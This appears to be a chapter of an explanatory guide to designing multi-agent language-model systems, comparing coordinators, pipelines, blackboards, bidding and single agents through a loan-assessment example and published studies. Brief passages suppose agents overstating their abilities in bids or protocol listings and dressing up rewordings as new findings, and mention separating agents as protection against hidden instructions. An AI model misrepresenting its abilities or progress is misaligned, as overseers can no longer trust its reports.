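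## How coordinating agents divide, assign and combine work

When several recommenders vote on a loan, something has to send them the file, collect their answers and decide whether to ask again. In most systems one central coordinator does this, and Weber reports that central control dominated in 2025. Published case studies from one software platform most often described either a router, which matches each request to a predefined task, or an "orchestrator", which works out the tasks itself.

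### The coordinator's loop

A central coordinator runs a loop like this:

```
read the goal, the policy and the limits
split the goal into tasks
repeat:
    choose an agent for each task that is ready
    send each agent its instructions and context
    collect the results
    resolve conflicts between the results
    if the goal is met: return the combined result
    if a limit is reached: refer the case to a person
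    otherwise: revise the list of tasks
```

In the loan case, the goal is a proposal to approve, decline or refer. The coordinator can have agents extract the cash flow and the debt payments at the same time, because neither depends on the other, but the ratio can't be calculated until both are known.

Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | Example of a failure in the loan case |
|---|---|
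| Read the goal | The coordinator takes "assess this application" as a request for a summary and never asks for a proposal |
| Split it | No task covers the applicant's equipment loan, so its payments never reach the analyst |
| Choose agents | The coordinator sends a handwritten ledger to an extractor built for printed tables |
| Send instructions and context | It asks for "cash flow" without giving the lender's definition |
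| Collect results | One agent returns nothing, and the coordinator carries on without it |
| Resolve conflicts | It averages $180,000 from the accounts and $189,000 from the bank statements, producing a figure that neither source supports |
| Replan or stop | It keeps requesting a statement that does not exist, or stops before a real one arrives |

A central coordinator is also a bottleneck for information. Suppose the extractor notices a letter saying that the applicant's largest customer is leaving. The recommender learns of it only if the extractor mentions it and the coordinator sees that it matters and passes it on. Anthropic points out that a coordinator's agents also work one after another unless the designers have them run in parallel, so the owner may pay for several agents without getting a faster answer.

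### A coordinator for headache diagnosis

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, built a coordinator to help family doctors recognise headaches caused by another illness, such as an infection or a tumour. Doctors look for "red flags" that call for urgent investigation. The researchers drew 141 features from ten clinical guidelines and settled on seven red flags, each with its own agent:

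- thunderclap headache, a severe pain that peaks within an hour
- meningismus, signs of irritation in the membranes around the brain
- papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve
- temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head
- systemic illness
- a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness on one side
- the first or worst headache of the patient's life, at age 40 or over

The coordinator reads the patient's notes and fills in three fields: the agents to call, a reason of at most 30 words, and supporting quotations from the notes. The chosen agents then work in parallel. Each answers yes or no for its own red flag and explains why.

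Small models sometimes choose an agent and then fail to call it, so ordinary code compares the list of chosen agents with the answers received. In the paper's example, the notes contain clues to both meningismus and temporal arteritis. The coordinator chooses both agents, but only the meningismus agent runs. The code detects the missing answer and starts the other agent, while the remaining five stay idle. The software then combines the answers, the evidence and a log of every call. Because the check relies on the coordinator's list, it cannot start an agent that the coordinator never chose.

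One test case was a 39-year-old man with cryptococcosis, a fungal infection. Two headache specialists had labelled the case with systemic illness and meningismus. When the system ran on the model Qwen-30b, it found both. The meningismus agent cited traces of the fungus in the man's spinal fluid, and the systemic illness agent cited the drugs suppressing his immune system. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, the system listed only systemic illness. The coordinator may have failed to choose the meningismus agent, or that agent may have answered no. Because the output lists only positive findings, it looks the same in both cases, which is a good reason to save the coordinator's choices along with the agents' answers.

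The full test used 90 published cases and five open models. The researchers compared a single model that judged all seven red flags at once with the coordinator and its seven agents. They tried each design with brief questions and with definitions and criteria from the guidelines. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the cases.

| Model | One model, brief question | One model, guideline criteria | Seven agents, brief questions | Seven agents, guideline criteria |
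|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Dividing the work among agents helped when each agent had clear criteria, but it made four of the five models perform worse when the agents had only brief questions. Wu and colleagues write that seven agents with guideline criteria did best on every model. On Llama-3.1-8b, however, a single model with a brief question scored slightly higher.

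The researchers acknowledge that even the best version is not ready for clinical use. On average per case, 60% of the flags it raised were right, and it raised 80% of the flags it should have. All the patients had a headache with an underlying cause, so the test doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm about an ordinary headache.

The study did not include a version in which code always ran all seven agents, so it doesn't show how much the coordinator itself contributed. That version would make more model calls, but it could not miss a red flag because a coordinator chose the wrong agents. It is probably the safer design for a short list of important checks. The lender could likewise use code to run every check its policy requires and let the coordinator only add others.

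### How often the coordinator is to blame

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined failed tasks in four centrally coordinated systems, built for research reports, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. People attributed failures in planning or choosing agents to the coordinator, and failures in using tools to a worker. The coordinator was responsible for 67.7% of failures on average, with a range from 64% in web browsing to 79% in document retrieval. The retrieval coordinator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. In some runs, a coordinator detected a worker's mistake and changed the plan, but then lost track of the task and either repeated itself or stopped too early.

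These figures probably overstate how much of the fault begins with the coordinator. A coordinator can often work around a worker's error, but doing so gives it more to reason about, which Zhu and colleagues say partly explains its high share of the fault. The coordinator also takes part in every step, so it has more chances to go wrong than any one worker. All four coordinators ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

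Another of their experiments shows how much a coordinator depends on its workers. The researchers measured how uncertain it was about which worker to call next. If pᵢ is the probability that it calls worker i, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is zero when the coordinator is sure of its choice. With seven workers, it reaches its maximum of 2.81 when all seven are equally likely. The researchers describe how H changes over a run with the formula

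H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The sine term represents swings in uncertainty, initially of size A, that die away as the coordinator solves the task. The logarithm represents a slow rise in uncertainty as the record of past steps gets longer. When the researchers replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence, A fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the coordinator's uncertainty therefore came from what the workers sent it, so better handoff records should make coordination easier too.

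The formula itself deserves less confidence. It has six adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it over six steps, so a close fit proves little. The logarithm also grows without limit, whereas H cannot exceed 2.81.

Zhu and colleagues then tried more than 20 models as coordinator on 679 tasks, with seven workers and a limit of 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks (44.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most individual steps right (60.8%) but completed only 29.3% of the tasks.

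Reducing GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to low cut its token use by 69% and raised its share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. The researchers suggest that a long chain of reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the effect may have shrunk or vanished. A lender choosing a coordinator should still test candidates on coordination, because skill at hard problems did not guarantee good coordination in this study.

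### Pipelines, teams and message buses

The simplest alternative to a central coordinator is the fixed script described earlier, which Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* calls the sequential pattern. It costs less and runs faster than having a model direct the work, but it can't skip a step or adapt to an unusual case. For example, the script would divide by zero for an applicant with no debts unless a programmer had added a branch for that case.

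A long-lived team suits a large batch of separate jobs. If 200 applications arrive overnight, the coordinator puts them in a queue, and each of five workers takes a new file when it finishes the last. These workers keep running between files and can build up experience, perhaps of how a particular bank lays out its statements, whereas a worker started for one small task normally ends after returning its result.

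Team members don't see each other's findings, though, so two of them might propose loans to companies with the same owner without noticing that the loans together exceed the lender's limit for one borrower. Anthropic adds that it is harder to tell when the whole team has finished, since one worker may need two minutes and another 20. For a lender, long-lived workers also carry a privacy risk, because a worker that still has the last applicant's figures in its context could mix them into the next applicant's file.

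With a message bus, agents react to events. An agent publishes a message under a topic, such as "accounts received", and the bus delivers it to every agent subscribed to that topic. The lender could add a fraud checker by subscribing it to "accounts received", without changing any other agent. Anthropic recommends this pattern when the next step depends on which events occur, as in investigating security alerts.

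The main danger of a bus is that it can drop or misdirect a message without any agent reporting an error, so the loan application stalls unnoticed. The lender would need a separate timer to detect applications with no recent activity. A chain of events is also harder to reconstruct afterwards than one coordinator's list of decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each task an identifier and including it in every message about that task.

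Agents can also talk to each other directly, in what Google Cloud calls a swarm. Any agent may then criticise another's work or hand it the task. The earlier link counts for four and ten agents follow a general rule. A coordinator with n workers needs n links, but if n agents can all talk to one another, the number is

n(n − 1)/2

Connecting 20 workers to a coordinator takes 20 links, while connecting every worker directly to every other takes 190. For 40 workers, the numbers are 40 and 780. A shared message bus also needs only one link per agent, although a single message may still reach all of them. Fewer links make a system easier to build and inspect, but whether they also improve its decisions depends on the task.

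Google Cloud advises developers to start with a single agent, and Anthropic advises those who need several to start with a central coordinator. Real systems often combine patterns. For example, the lender could run its required steps as a pipeline and call a coordinator only when a file does not fit those steps.

### Shared stores and the blackboard

Agents can also coordinate through a shared store, such as a database or document, that all of them can read and edit. Each agent looks for something it can add, writes its result there and looks again. Every agent can see a new finding immediately, so no coordinator has to work out who needs it. If one agent stops, the others can continue.

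The first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program built between 1971 and 1976, according to Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. The name comes from imagining experts gathered around a blackboard, each watching the board until it holds enough information for that expert to add something.

Corkill's *Blackboard Systems* (1991) describes a blackboard system as having three parts. The blackboard holds the input data and partial solutions. Knowledge sources are independent programs that can each solve some part of the problem. A separate control component selects which knowledge source runs next.

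The control component works in a cycle. Each knowledge source registers the kinds of change it responds to. When such a change occurs, the source quickly estimates how good its contribution would be and the resources it would need, without doing the work. The control component compares the estimates, runs the most promising source and starts again with the changes that result. It needs no expertise in the subject, because the sources supply the estimates.

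Corkill says that programs sharing a database without this third part, the control component, are not a blackboard system. Many current shared stores lack one. In the pattern that Anthropic describes, no central component chooses which agent acts next. Anthropic lists duplicated work and contradictory approaches among the pattern's weaknesses, and a control component exists largely to prevent such problems.

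Some recent designs have restored a form of control. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a language model repeatedly reads the blackboard and selects which agents act next. One agent checks the board for contradictions, and another maintains the quality of the messages there. The agents have no memories of their own and communicate only through the board.

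*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) describes a system in which a central agent posts requests for information on a shared blackboard instead of assigning work. Other agents decide whether to respond based on their own expertise. This helps when the central agent can't identify which of many files or specialists holds the answer.

A shared store also needs a rule for conflicting entries. The example code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* keeps the entry with the higher confidence, which is risky when language models are overconfident. The lender would do better to keep both entries and list the conflict, as its handoff record already does.

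Blackboards remained rare outside research. Corkill reports a conjecture by Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers, that they are worth the effort only for complex problems. Erman also suspected that developers often learn enough from building one to rewrite the application in a simpler form. Corkill adds that for years every team had to write the underlying software from scratch. Libraries now provide it, but Erman's two reasons still apply. After its agents have handled a few thousand files, a lender may find that a pipeline with three branches does the same job.

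### Bidding for tasks

A coordinator can also let agents compete for work. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) designed a way for networked computers to share tasks by negotiation. The computer that has a task is its manager, and the computer that carries it out is the contractor. Any computer can take either role, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the parts.

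Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles over a large area. Some computers, called nodes, have sensors but little processing power, and others have the processing power but no sensors. One round of bidding runs as follows:

1. Node 25 needs sensor data and broadcasts an announcement. It describes the task, says that bidders must have a sensor and be in area A, asks for their position and a list of their sensors, and sets a deadline.
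2. Each sensor node checks whether it is eligible and ranks the announcements it has received, preferring the nearest manager.
3. Shortly before the deadline, node 42 sends a bid with its position and its three sensors, S1, S2 and T1.
4. Node 25 compares the bids and picks a set of nodes that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from S1 and S2.
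5. Node 42 does the work and reports the results to node 25, which can end the contract early if it no longer needs them.

Both sides choose, each by its own standard. The sensor nodes want a nearby manager, and the manager wants good coverage.

If no node bids, the manager can find out why by asking every node to reply immediately with "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". If the nodes are busy or rank other tasks higher, the manager can announce the task again later. If none is eligible, it can relax the eligibility conditions. If the manager has already identified the right node, it can offer that node the task directly, without bidding.

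Negotiation takes messages and time, so it is worthwhile only when the best agent isn't obvious. For example, a lender might use an auction to choose among several extractors that differ in price, speed and skill with foreign documents, but an auction would be useless with only one extractor.

*Agora* (2026) adapts bidding to language models. Each agent's bid combines its estimated chance of success with its price and speed. The system first calibrates the estimate, p, and then raises it to a power γ of at most 1:

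v = p^γ

If γ is 0.5, raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 increases v by 0.067, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increases v by only 0.020. Small differences in p therefore matter less among agents that are all very likely to succeed, and the cheaper agent is more likely to win. The auction queries each eligible agent once per task, so five tasks with six eligible agents each require 30 extra queries before any work begins.

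Smith's sensor nodes could bid reliably because they reported facts, such as which sensors they had. A language model bidding for a task has to predict how well it will do, and an overconfident agent will win tasks that others would do better. Calibration reduces this problem, but agents that work for different owners may also have a reason to exaggerate.

### Stale copies of shared data

Whatever the pattern, agents that share data can end up working from different versions of it. Suppose the extractor records a cash flow of $190,000, the recommender reads the file, and the extractor then corrects the figure to $180,000. The stored figure is now correct, but the recommender still has the old one in its context and proposes approval.

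Agents can also erase each other's changes. If the analyst and the extractor both open version 4 of a file and then save their edits, the second save may overwrite the first. Programmers have long used locking or versioning to prevent this. With locking, one agent reserves the file and the others wait until it has finished. The lock needs a time limit, or an agent that crashes while holding it will block the others. With versioning, each agent includes the version number it started from when it saves. If the extractor has already saved version 5, the store rejects the analyst's edit of version 4, and the analyst has to read the file again.

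Dividing write access to the file also helps. If only the extractor can write the cash flow and only the analyst can write the ratio, neither can overwrite the other's figure.

An agent that saves nothing to the file can still act on an old copy of it. The recommender's proposal should therefore state which version of the file it used, so that code can check that the version is still current before the proposal reaches the credit officer.

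The simplest way to keep every agent up to date is to send each one the whole document at every step, but this is expensive. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, gives the example of five agents that take 50 steps with a planning document of 8,192 tokens:

5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens

Most of those tokens repeat text that has not changed. Parakhin proposes to borrow a solution from computer hardware. The cores of a processor keep their own copies of data from the main memory in small, fast stores called caches, so they face the same problem. A standard set of rules called MESI gives each copy one of four states:

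| State | Meaning for an agent's copy |
|---|---|
| Modified | The agent has changed the document and holds the only current copy |
| Exclusive | Only this agent has a copy, and it matches the store |
| Shared | Several agents have copies, and all are current |
| Invalid | Another agent has changed the document, so this copy is out of date |

When one agent changes the document, the software marks the other agents' copies as invalid, which takes only a short message. An agent with an invalid copy fetches the document again only if it needs it. Suppose five of the 50 steps change the planning document. Each of the five agents fetches it once at the start, and at worst the other four fetch it again after every change. That makes 5 + 5 × 4 = 25 transfers, or 204,800 tokens, a tenth of the original total.

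Parakhin also used a small formal model with three agents to check that the rules allow only one agent to write at a time, keep version numbers from going backwards, and prevent any agent from relying on an outdated copy for more than a set number of steps. In simulations, the method saved 84% to 95% of tokens, and it saved more when agents changed the documents less often.

These simulations counted tokens and did not test whether real agents made better decisions. The savings require agents to fetch documents as they need them, so the method saves no tokens in a system that puts every document into every prompt. Parakhin also acknowledges that the comparison with hardware is incomplete while messages are in transit, when an agent may not yet know that its copy is out of date.

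A processor core replaces an old value when it fetches a new one, but a language model that reads a corrected file may still have the old figure, and everything it concluded from that figure, in its context. After a correction, the lender should therefore restart the recommender with a clean context instead of just sending it the new number.

### When to stop

A pipeline stops after its last step, but agents that react to each other can keep exchanging messages indefinitely, so they need an explicit rule for when to stop. For example, the analyst writes that the cash flow looks seasonal. The recommender asks for monthly figures, the analyst supplies them and adds a comment, and the recommender answers the comment. Every message is reasonable, but the proposal has not changed since the second one. Anthropic calls this a reactive loop and notes that locking and versioning do not prevent it,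 because no agent is overwriting anything.

Anthropic and Google Cloud suggest several stopping rules, and each has a weakness:

| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed time or number of rounds | May cut off useful work |
| Stop when several rounds bring no new findings | Agents may present a rewording as a new finding |
| Stop when the agents agree | Agents may agree on a wrong answer |
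| Let one agent decide when the result is sufficient | That agent may stop too early or never |

The lender can make the second rule more reliable by having code track the cash flow, the debt payments, the list of open conflicts and the proposal. If none of these changes for two rounds, the discussion ends, however many messages the agents have written.

A hard limit should back up any other rule. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes setting an agent's resource limits and success criteria before it starts, and stopping it automatically if it exceeds a limit. An agent given these limits in advance can plan its work to fit them, which it cannot do if the software may interrupt it at any moment.

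Limits for individual agents can add up to far more than the designers intended. If a coordinator may run ten rounds with three workers, and each worker may make ten model calls per round, one file can use 300 worker calls without exceeding any limit. The lender should also limit the total number of calls for the whole file.

The software must also record why the work stopped, because a proposal that met all the criteria may read exactly like one the agents had reached when the budget ran out. If the budget ran out, the file should go to the credit officer with a list of the unfinished tasks.

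### What connection standards settle

Agents from different suppliers need a common message format. One current standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Weber describes it as a uniform way to specify which functions a service offers and how a model can call them. Another, Agent2Agent (A2A), from 2025, connects agents to each other and lets one send a task to another based on the recipient's listed skills.

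With such standards, the lender could replace its extractor with another supplier's without rewriting every connection. The standards are less useful for deciding how far to trust an agent. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (March 2026) finds that existing protocols do not adequately express how much authority passes to an agent along with a task. An agent may also wrongly advertise itself as an expert in tax returns, and the protocols do not distinguish an agent's own claims about its abilities from claims that someone else has confirmed.

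The paper proposes attaching a contract to each task, with limits such as a deadline and a budget. In its test, the contract increased a message from 972 to 1,497 bytes, and checking the deadline and budget took less than a millionth of a second. Both increases are negligible compared with the text and time involved in a single model call, so overhead is no reason to omit such limits.

A standard format doesn't ensure that two agents mean the same thing by a word. Smith noted in 1980 that the Contract Net specified what type of information belonged in each part of a message but left its users the difficult task of deciding the content. Current protocols have the same limitation, so using one doesn't establish which meaning of "cash flow" the lender intends.

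## When several agents do better than one

The lender could give the whole file to a single agent with all the tools instead of running four agents. Dividing the work adds messages, and each handoff can lose information. A team is therefore worthwhile only if it decides better, works faster or separates data that one agent should not hold together. Kim and colleagues tested whether teams decide better in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and an arrangement of agents.

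### One agent against four kinds of team

The study compared a single agent with the four arrangements introduced earlier. In the independent version, three agents worked alone and the aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised version, a coordinator and three workers worked together for up to five rounds, and in the decentralised version, three agents debated for three rounds. The hybrid version was the centralised one with some direct messages between agents.

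The agents ran on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts, and the researchers tried to match computing budgets so that a team could not score higher just by doing more work. The table shows the average share of tasks completed.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
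| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In financial analysis, a team of workers with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In crafting, which requires steps in a fixed order, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% (hybrid) to 70% (independent). Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

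Dividing a task among agents can waste effort, as happened in one crafting task. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between the agents used up budget that the team needed for reasoning.

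Financial questions divide more naturally into separate tasks. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, then followed up one lead at a time, and its search was narrow. In the centralised team, one agent examined news and regulation, another examined filings, and a third examined business operations, all at the same time. The coordinator then combined their findings.

Most of that gain seems to come from several agents searching at once rather than from coordination. The independent agents exchanged no messages, yet they scored about 55%, roughly 70% of the way from the single agent's score to the centralised team's.

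### Turns, messages and tokens

Kim and colleagues define overhead as the extra turns a team takes compared with one agent. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent 7.2, so its overhead was

(27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 ≈ 285%

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success | Success per token, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.00 |
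| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.35 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 0.20 |

Based on the published number of messages per turn, the three kinds of team whose agents communicate each sent about 11 messages per task. The hybrid team took many more turns than the other two but didn't send more messages or succeed more often.

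The last column casts doubt on how well the budgets matched. The paper reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement. But the centralised team and the single agent had nearly the same success rate, and the single agent had about three times as much success per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The published settings also allow a single agent 10 iterations and a coordinator's three workers up to 45 between them. These differences would, if anything, favour the teams.

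A curve fitted to average results for teams of at most four agents predicts that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 for a team of ten. The prediction for ten is a rough guess because it extrapolates well beyond four agents.

A lender might use a cheaper model for some roles to save money. On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company in three centralised teams. Teams scored two to five points higher when the workers had the strong model than when the coordinator had it, but both versions did worse than a team in which every agent used the strong model.

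### What the error figures measure

The study's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks on average.

The paper uses two measures of error. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

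(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table above give 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams, which is hardly any change.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. The ranking is puzzling because the independent agents scored worst on a measure of coordination failure, although they did not coordinate. After the researchers controlled for a system's other features, this measure was not significantly related to success (p = 0.658).

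Counts of specific mistakes give clearer evidence for having a coordinator. Agents in centralised teams overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. In hybrid teams, however, misread messages and conflicting assignments caused errors in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

### How far to trust the prediction formula

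Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a system's success from the model's ability, the task and the arrangement of agents. It explained 37.3% of the variation in data left out of the fitting. A simpler version that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

The formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out. It did worse on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that a hybrid team would do best with all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did. The best team still beat a single agent with each model, by 7% to 41% in relative terms.

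The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement. The rule also matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repairs and command-line work. But each of those scores came from only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of 20 points either way, and the comparison was between one agent and whichever of the four teams did best. The rule did not hold in office work, where decentralised teams beat a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the tasks.

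The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The result that stayed significant after both of the paper's corrections is that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which mainly reflects how easy the tasks are. The term that tests whether extra agents help less on those tasks was not significant after either correction (p = 0.084 and p = 0.105).

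Single agents have also improved considerably since the study, whose strongest models were about a year old by late 2026. The researchers did not tune the prompts for each model. The contrast between divisible and sequential work will probably hold longer than any exact threshold.

### Separating coordination from information

A team of agents often does better than one agent because it has more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that most comparisons confuse this effect with the effect of coordination. If the team has more tool calls, more retrieved documents or longer transcripts, its better score may come from the extra information. They treat coordination, roughly the topology and coordination policy described earlier, as a separate layer of design, so a researcher can change it while keeping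 the agents and their information the same.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. The developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that each helper explores a different aspect of the question in its own context and passes on only the most important findings. That is a good reason to use a team for research, but it means the team could take in more material than the single agent, so the test cannot show what coordination would add if both had read the same things.

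Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to remove this difference. They gave five arrangements the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, with no web search. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. The arrangements could use different total amounts of computing, which the researchers reported.

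They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), which has three components:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Lower Brier scores are better. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events. If 10% of a lender's borrowers default, a recommender that predicts a 10% chance of default for every applicant has perfect calibration and no resolution. Its Brier score is 0.09, which looks good, but its forecasts cannot help the lender choose among applicants.

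The two researchers predicted how each arrangement would affect calibration and resolution, and three of their five predictions held. Two arrangements offered the best balance of accuracy and cost, but no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A larger test might find real differences, but this one gives little reason to expect a large gain from rearranging agents that all have the same information.

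### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Anthropic tested much larger teams on finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, a task that divides easily. It gave 45 agents the same instructions and a shared forum, and each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone on sections of code that Anthropic assigned them.

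| Claude Mythos Preview | Agents working alone | 45 agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 310,000 | about 102,000 |

When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, which the other agents had to search, the team and those agents needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team appears three times as efficient overall, but about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code. Its freedom to search elsewhere may therefore explain much of the apparent advantage.

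The forum did lead agents to build their own tools and begin to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Together the two methods found 275 flaws, only 12 of which were found by both. The team of 45 missed nine that the agents working alone had found. A company that cares more about finding flaws than about cost could use both methods.

A better model made much more difference than either method. In a coordinated search, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview team found.

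### Building a game together

In the vulnerability search, an agent that missed a flaw did not delay the others. Anthropic's second experiment required agents to build on each other's work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces, steep learning curves and a speed unsuited to human players.

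Anthropic tracked the share of proposed changes that agents merged into the shared code. This share fell as teams grew, most steeply with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents using these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

Teams of agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only teams running on Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while also sharing files. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

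The experiment shows that agents can merge most of their changes without making a good product. A lender would make a similar mistake if it counted completed handoffs instead of correct proposals. The experiment had no single-agent version, so it cannot show whether one agent would have built a better game.

### The case for a single agent

Developers have argued about when several agents do better than one since at least 2025. LangChain's *how and when to build multi agent systems* contrasts two posts from that year. In one, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that dividing work among agents makes it harder to give each one the context it needs. In the other, Anthropic described how it built a research system with several agents.

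By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many business customers to use fewer agents. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends folding many subagents, which work under a coordinator, into one main agent with "skills". A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, which the agent loads only when it needs them. The main agent keeps the full history, so nothing has to pass through a summary. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, one agent with skills frequently gave better results than either a team of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay.

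Companies often give each department its own subagent, so the system mirrors the organisation chart. One company used a dozen specialist subagents for a customer-facing service and struggled to keep their tone consistent and their answers fast. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, describes a related problem in which each department improves its own part but nobody measures the overall result.

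A shopping example shows why such divisions work badly. It comes from another Anthropic guide, summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*. A request to return an item may involve the customer's past orders, current basket and the product catalogue. Separate agents for these areas must either fetch the same data repeatedly or pass the request back and forth, which uses more tokens and adds seconds of delay.

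The published evidence for this advice is thin. Anthropic does not name the companies or give full results, and Cornelißen reports only one measurement, from a customer whose single agent was about twice as fast as its earlier team of agents. Companies that ask for help may also be the ones whose agent teams were working badly.

### The case for keeping several

Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

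- A single agent's results measurably worsen as its context fills up.
- Several tasks can run at the same time, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

It also uses several agents to check work and to separate permissions. Both it and supporters of teams would use several agents to read widely in parallel. They disagree mostly about whether to divide one connected task by subject or department.

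Willison (2026) considers subagents useful mainly because they save space in the main agent's context. For example, a subagent can run a long series of software tests and report only the failures. Willison also notes that subagents can speed up edits to files that do not depend on each other. However, Willison warns against creating dozens of specialist subagents, because the main agent can review its own work if it has enough tokens left.

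Saving context does not necessarily save money, because the subagent still has to read the long test report even if the main agent never sees it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, a subagent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation.

Some data needs to be kept separate regardless of how that affects accuracy. The guide to shopping agents makes an exception for a company that already has a separate system with strict compliance requirements, and advises handing the whole conversation over to that system. The lender also has reasons to keep its extractor and verifier separate. A single agent with skills would have everything in its context, so the lender would lose the protection against hidden instructions and the independent second reading of page 7.

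### A test for the lender

The lender can settle most of this by running several designs on its own files. The test should include past applications close to the 1.25 threshold and some with unusual paperwork. Experienced officers need to agree beforehand on the right proposal for each application. Repayment records are not enough, because they exist only for loans the lender approved.

1. Build the best single agent the lender can, with the policy and procedures as skills and ordinary code to calculate the ratio.
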